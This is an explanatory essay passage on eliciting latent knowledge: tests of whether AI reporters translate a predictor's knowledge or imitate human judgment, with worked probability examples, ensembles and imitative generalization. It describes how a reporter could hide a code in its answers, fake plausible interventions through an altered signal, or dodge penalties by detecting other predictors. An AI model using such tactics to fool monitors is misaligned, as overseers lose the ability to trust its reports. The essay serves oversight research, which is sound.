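Tests on language models start with the simpler question of whether the answers depend on the activations at all. The text-only comparison by Li and colleagues tested this. They also suggest looking for inputs to which the verbalizer and the target model would respond differently. If the verbalizer's answer changes when it receives the target's activations, it may well be reading them.

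*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) includes a cleaner control in its benchmark. Each target model has one of 20 secret words. An oracle sees only a target's activations and a question that is the same for all 20 words, so without the activations no method could be right more than one time in 20. All four oracles beat this rate with every method, over 6,000 samples for each combination of method and oracle. Their answers therefore depend on the activations, though an oracle could still be using them only to reconstruct the text.

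At each layer of an oracle trained on a copy with a secret word, Bersia and Gaintseva ranked that word among the possible next words and compared its rank with the rank in the original oracle. The ranks were close in the early layers, but from the middle layers onwards the word ranked lower than in the original oracle, and it fell behind most sharply near the end. The failure therefore occurs between receiving the information and expressing it. Researchers must suspect a particular word to use this method, so confirming a blind spot is easier than discovering one.

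They also warn about probes. Their probes identified the secret word from the target models' activations almost perfectly, even when the prompt was unrelated to the word. The same fine-tuned models supplied both the training and test examples, so the probes may have been identifying the model instead of the word. If so, their accuracy would not show that the model was using the concept at that moment.

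Some methods reward answers that depend on the predictor in a useful way. A common proposal in the ELK contest was to train a second AI to reconstruct the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and to reward the reporter if this worked. The Alignment Research Center objects that the reporter could use its answers as a code. It could vary their wording, or make up claims about things people are unsure of, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The second AI could learn the code, so the answers would carry a lot of information about the predictor without describing what the predictor knows.

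Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) use a similar objective. As *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains, one language model turns an activation into a text description, another turns the description back into an activation, and training minimizes the reconstruction error. The descriptions are readable, although the objective doesn't explicitly reward readability. They also contain verifiably false claims about the target model's input, and the rate of false claims doesn't decrease with training. This shows that a description can be good enough for reconstruction and still be partly false, though it doesn't prove that the descriptions contain a code.

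### Changing the predictor's state

Abram Demski proposed using the reporter to make changes in the predictor. A person picks a question and an answer different from the one the reporter gave, such as "the diamond was stolen". The developers search for the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give this answer. They then rerun the parts of the predictor that depend on the change and ask the reporter other questions about the new state, and the person judges whether its answers are plausible.

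Applying this to one concept at a time could separate translation from simulation. The Alignment Research Center doesn't discuss this use, but it follows from the definitions of the two. Developers would try to change an answer while keeping the actions and the forecast video the same. A translated answer can change because it depends on facts behind the video, while an uninformed simulated answer stays fixed because it depends only on the actions and the video. If the answer about the diamond changes and no intervention changes the answer about tampering, the reporter translates the first and simulates the second.

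Testing for an informed simulator takes a further step, because its simulated answers also depend on translated facts. In the earlier door and camera example, changing the door from closed to open raises the reported chance of theft from 0% to 1%, even though the video is the same. To find out whether the reporter translates the theft, developers would have to change whether the theft happens and keep the door fixed. An informed simulator's answer about the theft would then stay the same.

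All this assumes that someone can make the right change. If each answer depends on many scattered parts of the predictor, there may be no small change that corresponds to "the diamond was stolen". Using the reporter to find the change also creates a way to cheat, which is the Alignment Research Center's main counterexample. The reporter watches one fixed part of the predictor's state, called the signal:

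1. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human who sees the video.
2. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter reads the alteration as a coded description of the imagined change, such as "suppose the diamond was stolen".
3. It then simulates a human who has seen the video and is answering questions about that imagined case.

Writing a short code into the signal is a much smaller change than constructing a real theft in the predictor's state, so the search will return the code. The reporter's answers will all fit the imagined theft and seem plausible to the person, even though no theft has taken place in the predictor's model and the reporter has translated nothing.

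The counterexample is most convincing when training rewards passing the test, because otherwise a reporter has little use for a signal. Once a reporter is trained, developers could also make changes without its help, such as altering the vault's actions and rerunning the predictor. But the human simulator also reads the actions, so developers would have to choose changes whose effects people cannot work out.

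Researchers can already carry out something like Demski's procedure with NLAs by editing a description, turning it back into an activation and putting that into the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a case in which changing "rewarded" to "penalized" altered the reconstructed activation enough to change the model's behavior. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" had a similar effect.

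The same work argues that reconstruction alone cannot distinguish between rival explanations of a state. For example, a state might be active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". One explanation is that the model is deciding to soften bad news, and this predicts what the model will do if researchers alter the state. A description that only lists the words makes no such prediction. Both might allow an accurate reconstruction, so researchers would have to alter the state to find out which is right.

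This matters for reporters that translate facts but imitate human explanations of their causes. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, tested whether tools for reading activations would help an AI agent judge claims that some feature of a prompt causes a behavior. The tools didn't help overall. In one case, an NLA's output helped the agent attribute an error to misleading parameter names in the prompt, but in others the output missed the relevant information or misled the agent. The outputs almost always described both the feature and the behavior, which the agent could usually see in the transcript anyway, but almost never stated that one caused the other. This gap doesn't show that the tools imitate human explanations, but it suggests that a tool's success on questions about facts is weak evidence that it will answer questions about causes correctly.

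### Cases whose answers the trainers never used

Developers can also test a reporter against facts they kept out of its training, such as readings from a scale under the pedestal. If the scale reveals thefts that the labelers missed, a reporter that translates the diamond's position gets these cases right, while one that simulates the labelers gets them wrong.

Christiano and colleagues similarly recommend testing training methods by training reporters on weaker data and evaluating them against overseers whose judgments were held out. They would also like to withhold some of the reporters' training data from the predictor, so that it is uncertain what human evaluators can notice.

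Such a test needs a large sample as well as separate scores for each concept. If a reporter errs on 10% of tampering cases, it has about a 4% chance of answering all of 30 independent cases correctly. To rule out an error rate of 1% with similar confidence, developers would need about 300 cases. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of tampering in the sample.

Passing is also weaker evidence of translation than it seems. A reporter that reasons as well as possible within human concepts also passes on tampering that a human operator planned, as the example of the camera's hundred weaknesses showed. The cases that would distinguish this reporter from one that translates depend on knowledge no human has. An operator might stumble on such an attack by chance, but would be as surprised as any observer and couldn't label it correctly.

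A reporter's wrong answer can also be misleading. If the question is what an encrypted message says, the operator knows the answer but the predictor can't work it out, so a wrong answer doesn't show whether the reporter is simulating human judgment. Each test case therefore needs some evidence that the predictor knew the truth.

Even for simple facts, this evidence can depend on how researchers ask. *Activation Oracles* tested models that had learned biographies of invented people. The models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing scores 50%. With only yes-or-no questions, researchers might have concluded that the models had learned almost nothing. In the Llama and Qwen families, the oracles that read the activations did better than the models themselves on the yes-or-no questions. The comparison between a reader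 and its target thus depends on the question format, and a concept might seem untranslated in one format and translated in another.

Some recent work takes held-out answers from the target model's own reasoning. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, a separate language model splits the written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The oracle receives activations from the first part only, so it cannot find the answer by reconstructing the text around them. It might still guess how the reasoning continues, as a good reader could. Comparing it with a model that reads the first part as text would show how much the activations add.

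Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, use auditing tasks to test whether NLAs can reveal a model's latent knowledge, recognize that a hint misled the model, and catch a fabrication that the model doesn't mention. Scores on all the tasks rose early in training, but longer training lowered some of them. An NLA can therefore lose the ability to reveal one kind of fact as training continues, so developers would have to repeat these tests on every version they use.

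## What overseers can still do with a partly honest reporter

Developers who run these tests will learn something about where a reporter translates, but they may still have to use one that sometimes simulates. How much it helps depends on which answers it translates and how much the developers know about the rest.

### What the owner knows about the gaps

Suppose the vault's search proposes a plan whose forecast video looks normal, and the owner thinks there is a 20% chance that the plan involves tampering with the camera. The owner asks the reporter whether it does. There is a 30% chance that the reporter translates this question and answers correctly. Otherwise it simulates human judgment and answers no, because a person watching the video would see nothing wrong. Posting guards who would stop any tampering costs 10, unstopped tampering costs 100, and dropping a plan costs nothing because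 the search can find another. These numbers are invented.

If the reporter answers yes, the owner drops the plan, because only a translator would give that answer. If it answers no, the owner should post guards whenever the remaining chance of tampering is above 10%.

| Owner | Chance of tampering after a "no" | Response to a "no" | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no reporter | 20% (no answer) | Posts guards | 10 |
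| Knows which questions the reporter translates | 0% if this is one of them, 20% if not | Posts guards only if it is not | 7 |
| Knows only that it translates some | 15% | Posts guards | 9.4 |
| Wrongly believes it translates all | 15%, but believes 0% | Does nothing | 14 |

The probability that tampering occurs and the reporter misses it is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The reporter answers "no" with probability 0.8 + 0.14 = 0.94, so by Bayes' rule the probability of tampering after a "no" is 0.14 / 0.94, or about 15%.

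An owner gets the most from the reporter when they know which questions it answers by translating the AI's knowledge. They can rely on those answers and ignore the rest, which only repeat what a person would conclude from the video.

If the owner knows only that some answers are translations, the surprising answers provide most of the value, because a simulator wouldn't give them. The reporter could still misread what the AI knows. If it wrongly reported tampering in 1% of safe plans, the chance of tampering after a "yes" would be 88% instead of 100%.

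Only the mistaken owner can do worse than an owner with no reporter. With these costs, that owner does worse on average only if the chance that the reporter translates the question is below 50%.

### Why a few plain questions may be enough

Christiano and colleagues argue that people could avoid every plan that relies on tampering if they got an honest answer to one question, whether the video shows what is actually happening in the room. A "no" is enough to reject a plan. The question is also easy to state, because it is about the room and not about what the AI is trying to do or whether it is lying.

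Asking whether the distant future is good would go far beyond narrow elicitation, so they also sketch how people could leave such questions to their wiser future selves. A person would ask about the next 24 hours in each possible future, such as whether they have eaten and whether anyone has harmed them. They would then pick the future self they most trust to make the next decision. That self would pick a successor the same way, and so on until one was wise enough to judge the long run.

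This proposal is rough, and it assumes that an AI can keep people safe and fairly happy while it gathers resources for them, and that those people reason sensibly. Christiano and colleagues accept that small errors at each step could make the chain go wrong, as they could in ordinary life without AI. A partial translator would add worse errors, because it would simulate the same concept at every step and its mistakes would not cancel out.

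The question about the video combines several others, such as whether the pictures come from the camera and whether the people on screen are actors. A reporter could translate what the AI knows about the camera and imitate human judgment about the actors.

Overseers can ask about each link in an object's history separately. When it is unclear what an object is, Christiano and colleagues suggest asking where it came from, then where that came from, back to something that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The diamond's owner could ask whether the object on the pedestal is the one that was there an hour ago, whether that was the one from yesterday, and so on back to the day the owner put it there. One translated "no" is enough to reject the plan, so a theft escapes notice only if the reporter imitates human judgment about every link that the theft breaks.

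Christiano and colleagues also suggest a way to handle the subtle manipulation that narrow elicitation misses. In one of their examples, someone watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer, and five years later decides to devote their time to making paperclips. Nothing that happens in between looks wrong. Christiano and colleagues hope to catch such cases by comparing many futures that seemed equally good to the person in advance. The person has no interest in paperclips in almost all of them, which is a reason to distrust the future in which they do.

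But the exception may be the healthy case. Most possible mixtures of gases might slowly drive people mad, so a method that trusted the majority would treat people who breathe normal air as the exception. Christiano and colleagues would therefore favor conditions close to those humans are adapted to. They call the approach a best guess that needs much more work.

### Why tampering matters more than the door

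In the earlier example with the door and the camera, a translated report of tampering raised the chance of theft to 5%, while a translated report of an open door raised it only to 1%. Counting the owner's trips to the vault shows what this difference is worth. Out of 200,000 situations, the human's model predicts 10,000 thefts, of which 9,900 are visible on video and 100 are hidden. Suppose that the owner visits the vault when the video looks safe but the reporter gives a warning:

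| Translated report that leads to a visit | Visits | Hidden thefts found |
|---|---|---|
| Open door | 10,100 | 100 |
| Camera tampering | 2,000 | 100 |
| Open door and camera tampering | 200 | 100 |

All three rules find every hidden theft, because in this model a hidden theft requires both an open door and tampering. Relying on the report of tampering takes about a fifth as many visits as relying on the report of an open door.

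The answer about tampering is also less sensitive to mistakes in the human's model. If a thief tunnels through the floor and hacks the camera to hide the theft, asking about the door won't alert the owner, because the door is closed, but asking about the camera will.

A true "no" is also more useful when the question is whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The owner can then believe everything else the video shows, including things nobody thought to ask about, whereas knowing that the door is closed helps the owner learn little else.

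### Narrow reporters as anchors

Christiano and colleagues hope that a reporter that translates what the AI knows about only one kind of question could also help train a general reporter. Developers would first train a narrow reporter on a single question, such as whether anyone has tampered with the camera, and find grounds to trust it. Then they would run both reporters on situations too complicated for people to label, and penalize the general reporter whenever its answer to that question differed from the narrow reporter's.

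The narrow reporter gives correct answers in cases where people would be wrong, which human labels lack. With these answers in training, a reporter that only simulates human judgment would do badly. But a reporter could still agree with the narrow reporter about tampering and simulate human judgment on everything else.

The earlier complexity example suggests when that would happen. There, translation cost 5 for the door, 20 for the diamond and 400 for tampering, the human model cost 100, and each simulated concept added 3. Leaving out the cost of the switch, the simplest general reporters are these:

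| Anchor | Translate everything | Translate only the anchored concept | Simplest reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 425 | 111 | Mixture |
| Tampering | 425 | 506 | Direct translator |

An anchor on the door changes almost nothing. An anchor on tampering forces the general reporter to include the most complex translation. Translating the door and the diamond as well then adds 25 to its complexity, while including the human model to simulate them would add 106, so the direct translator becomes the simplest option.

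This result depends on how much the human model adds to the reporter's total. If the reporter can reuse the predictor's model of people without adding to that total, simulating the door and the diamond adds only 6, and the mixture again has the lower total, 406 to 425.

A more serious problem is that the most useful anchor is the hardest to obtain. In the same example, the complexity penalty turned the reporter trained only on tampering questions into a simulator. Developers who trusted this reporter would train the general reporter to copy its mistakes. Christiano and colleagues expect the same problem for any narrow question if the predictor becomes large enough.

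Developers therefore can't trust a narrow reporter just because it answers labeled questions correctly. It also has to be right in cases that fooled the people who wrote its labels, and developers need evidence that it got those answers by reading the predictor and not by reasoning more carefully from the video. It has to be right in every kind of situation where they use it as an anchor, since a reporter for a single question can still translate in some situations and imitate human judgment in others. Developers have to repeat these checks each time the predictor changes.

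If overseers can't establish all this, they can keep the narrow reporter out of training and compare its answers with the general reporter's. Where the two disagree, at least one is wrong. If the reporters were trained to agree, the comparison would no longer be an independent test.

### Many reporters and one warning rule

Developers who can't find a reporter they trust can train a group of them, called an ensemble, and reject a plan if any of them reports tampering. Christiano and colleagues say they would do this if somebody gave them a powerful AI and very little time to prepare. Without an ensemble, they would probably recommend a much more conservative approach.

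If one reporter raises an alarm that a person watching the video would not have raised, developers should take it seriously even if all the other reporters disagree. This advice assumes that a reporter that does well in training and then fails on harder cases is probably doing something like human simulation. Such a reporter would say what people would believe, so it probably wouldn't raise that alarm.

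Suppose each of *n* reporters has a probability *p* of translating the question. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one translates it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of five reporters independently has a 30% chance of translating a question, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. But if they share the same bias, so that either all five translate the question or none does, the chance is still 30%.

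Real ensembles probably fall between these extremes. Suppose the predictor is equally likely to represent tampering in an easy form, which each reporter has a 55% chance of translating, or a difficult form, which each has a 5% chance of translating. Each reporter's average chance is still 30%, but the chance that at least one of five translates it is 60%. With 20 reporters it is 82%, compared with more than 99.9% if the reporters succeeded or failed independently.

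This is why Christiano and colleagues want the reporters to differ in as many ways as possible, including their architecture, their training algorithm and the people who write their labels. They would also train some reporters on a small amount of very carefully checked data and combine different penalties. One penalty would apply to any reporter that works equally well with many other predictors. This should affect a simulator, which needs only the video and the actions, but not a translator, which depends on the details of one predictor. However, a simulator could avoid this penalty by giving nonsense answers whenever it detects a different predictor.

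Bersia and Gaintseva's "leaf" and "moon" oracles each missed the word the other could detect, so developers who used both could have noticed both words. This is some evidence that different training can produce different gaps. But these gaps came from the activations used in training. If tampering is hard to translate regardless of training, every reporter may have the same gap.

The warning rule works much better than a majority vote. With five independent reporters and *p* = 30%, the chance that a majority translates the question is only 16%. The Alignment Research Center makes a similar point about contest entries that would select reporters for agreeing with one another. If training tends to produce a particular human simulator, selecting for agreement will favor it even when the ensemble contains some translators. The center also thinks that getting one direct translator into the ensemble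 would capture most of the value.

Under a warning rule, false alarms add up across reporters. If each of five reporters misreads 2% of safe plans, independently of the others, the ensemble rejects about 10% of safe plans. The earlier proposal was to give each reporter a random part of the predictor's state, so that only about one reporter in 2,700 could translate but not simulate. With a warning rule, developers wouldn't need to know which one it was, but with 2,700 reporters and a false alarm rate of 0.1% each, the ensemble would reject 93% of safe plans.

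Christiano and colleagues note that their argument fails if developers train any reporter to give alarming answers, or to differ from the others for the sake of being different. A simulator trained this way could report tampering without using anything the predictor knows, so an alarm would no longer be a sign of translation.

Developers could also make the opposite mistake. Suppose a translator reports hidden tampering, and someone checks the video, sees nothing wrong, and marks the report as a false alarm. If developers then retrain the reporter on that label, they teach it to simulate human judgment. They should correct an alarm only when they have better evidence than the video.

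Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that an ensemble, along with their other practical suggestions, would work when the main difficulty is that the predictor's concepts differ from human ones. They expect these methods to fail for models large enough to run learning or planning processes internally, because such a process can have knowledge of its own that the reporter would also need to elicit.

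### Recovering a translator from a mixture

A reporter that sometimes imitates human judgment may still contain a part that translates what the AI knows. If every good strategy for answering the training questions has to use translation at some point, developers might be able to learn that part and discard the rest. Christiano and colleagues propose doing this with imitative generalization, a method in which people, rather than a neural network, decide how to generalize from the training data to new cases.

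Let *z* be a proposed change to how people understand the world, such as a new fact or an annotated model. The method searches for the *z* with the highest value of

log P(*z*) + sum of log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *z*).

P(*z*) is how plausible people find the change *z* before they see the data, *x*ᵢ is a situation in the training data, and *y*ᵢ is what happened in it. P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *z*) is the probability that people with AI assistants would assign to that outcome if they accepted *z*. A model learns to imitate these judgments, so the search can consider many changes without asking people about each one. People then use the best *z* to judge new cases.

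The earlier example of the memory accesses shows how this could work. People expected the video to look safe in 2% of cases with these accesses, but the predictor expected 50%. Let *z* be the claim that the accesses help to corrupt the camera, and suppose people consider it 1,000 times less plausible than their existing view. If the video looks safe in 10 of 20 cases, the data favor *z* by a factor of

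(0.5 / 0.02)¹⁰ × (0.5 / 0.98)¹⁰ ≈ 10¹¹.

This easily outweighs the initial doubt. People who accept *z* will suspect tampering when they see the accesses.

Imitative generalization doesn't solve ELK by itself. The *z* that gives the best forecasts might not include concepts such as "diamond", so people could use it to forecast the video without learning where the diamond is. It might also use the word "diamond" with a different meaning, which would be worse if nobody noticed. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a forum post about an earlier form of the idea, treats it as an instructive exercise, not a complete plan for aligning AI.

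Christiano and colleagues would combine it with the training penalties as follows:

1. People with AI assistants do the reporter's own training task. They answer the labeled questions and incur the same penalties, for example for computation.
2. A search finds the information that helps them score best. If the best strategies all rely on translation, this information will include a translator. It will also include shortcuts, such as answering "safe" as soon as it is clear that nobody will notice a theft.
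3. After training, developers ask the same people to use the information to give true answers. They keep the translator and ignore the shortcuts.

Here, people can separate the translator from the shortcuts, whereas ordinary training would leave the two mixed in the reporter's weights.

Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that better penalties would make a typical bad reporter use translation. That estimate doesn't cover the plan's second requirement, that imitative generalization find strategies at least as good as those ordinary training finds. They think people's judgment about what is plausible could give imitative generalization an advantage. But people also need the translator in a form they can use, and this may take more computation than leaving it inside a network. If the two requirements were independent and had chances of, say, 40% and 50%,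 the plan would have a 20% chance of working.

How much a recovered translator would help depends on the kind of mixture. The reporter that answers "safe" if it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is contains a translator for the question it gets wrong, so removing the shortcut would fix its answer. But the fastest mixture in the earlier toy model translated the door and the diamond and simulated tampering. A good score on that task doesn't require a translator for tampering, so the search would not favor one.

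### A planner that looks for the gaps

The calculations above treat the chance of a harmful plan as fixed, but a capable planner will tend to find plans whose harms the reporter doesn't translate. In the first example, the chance could rise from the owner's 20% to nearly 100% after a long search.

The objection is strong if the reporter translates only some of the means by which a plan could do harm, because the planner can use others. It is much weaker if the reporter translates a fact that every harmful plan must change:

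| Question that the reporter always translates | Theft that gets past it |
|---|---|
| Is the door open? | A thief tunnels through the floor |
| Has anyone tampered with the camera? | A thief swaps the diamond for a glass copy |
| Is the diamond in the room? | None |

A thief can avoid the door or leave the camera alone, but every theft removes the diamond from the room. If the reporter always translates correctly whether the diamond is there, a longer search won't find a theft that gets past it, even if the reporter imitates human judgment on everything else. Whether the translated questions cover the outcome the owner cares about matters more than how many there are.

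If the owner asked only whether the diamond is safe, a plan that protects it by injuring a guard would pass. Asking about tampering as well is therefore still useful, because if the camera is working, the owner can see the injured guard without having thought to ask.

For people's safety, the equivalent questions would be whether the people on camera are real, alive and well. Christiano and colleagues think these questions will have clear answers as long as things are going well, so people could keep the list of questions short by rejecting any plan for which the answers became unclear. But the argument works only if the reporter translates the answers to these questions, and whether a healthy-looking person is really healthy may be harder to translate than where a diamond is.

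A reporter that translates only part of what the predictor knows may miss a theft, because the planner may find one that the predictor stores in a form the reporter can't translate. The owner could guard against this by rejecting every plan outside the situations where the reporter is known to translate. This would rule out some good plans, and it might leave the owner unable to stop a thief whom only an unusual plan could defeat.

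If the owner knows where a reporter's gaps are, they can post guards there even when nobody can close the gaps. Otherwise, they can use an ensemble of reporters, so the planner has to find a plan that fools all of them at once. This is much harder than fooling one reporter if their gaps differ, but no harder if they all have the same gap.
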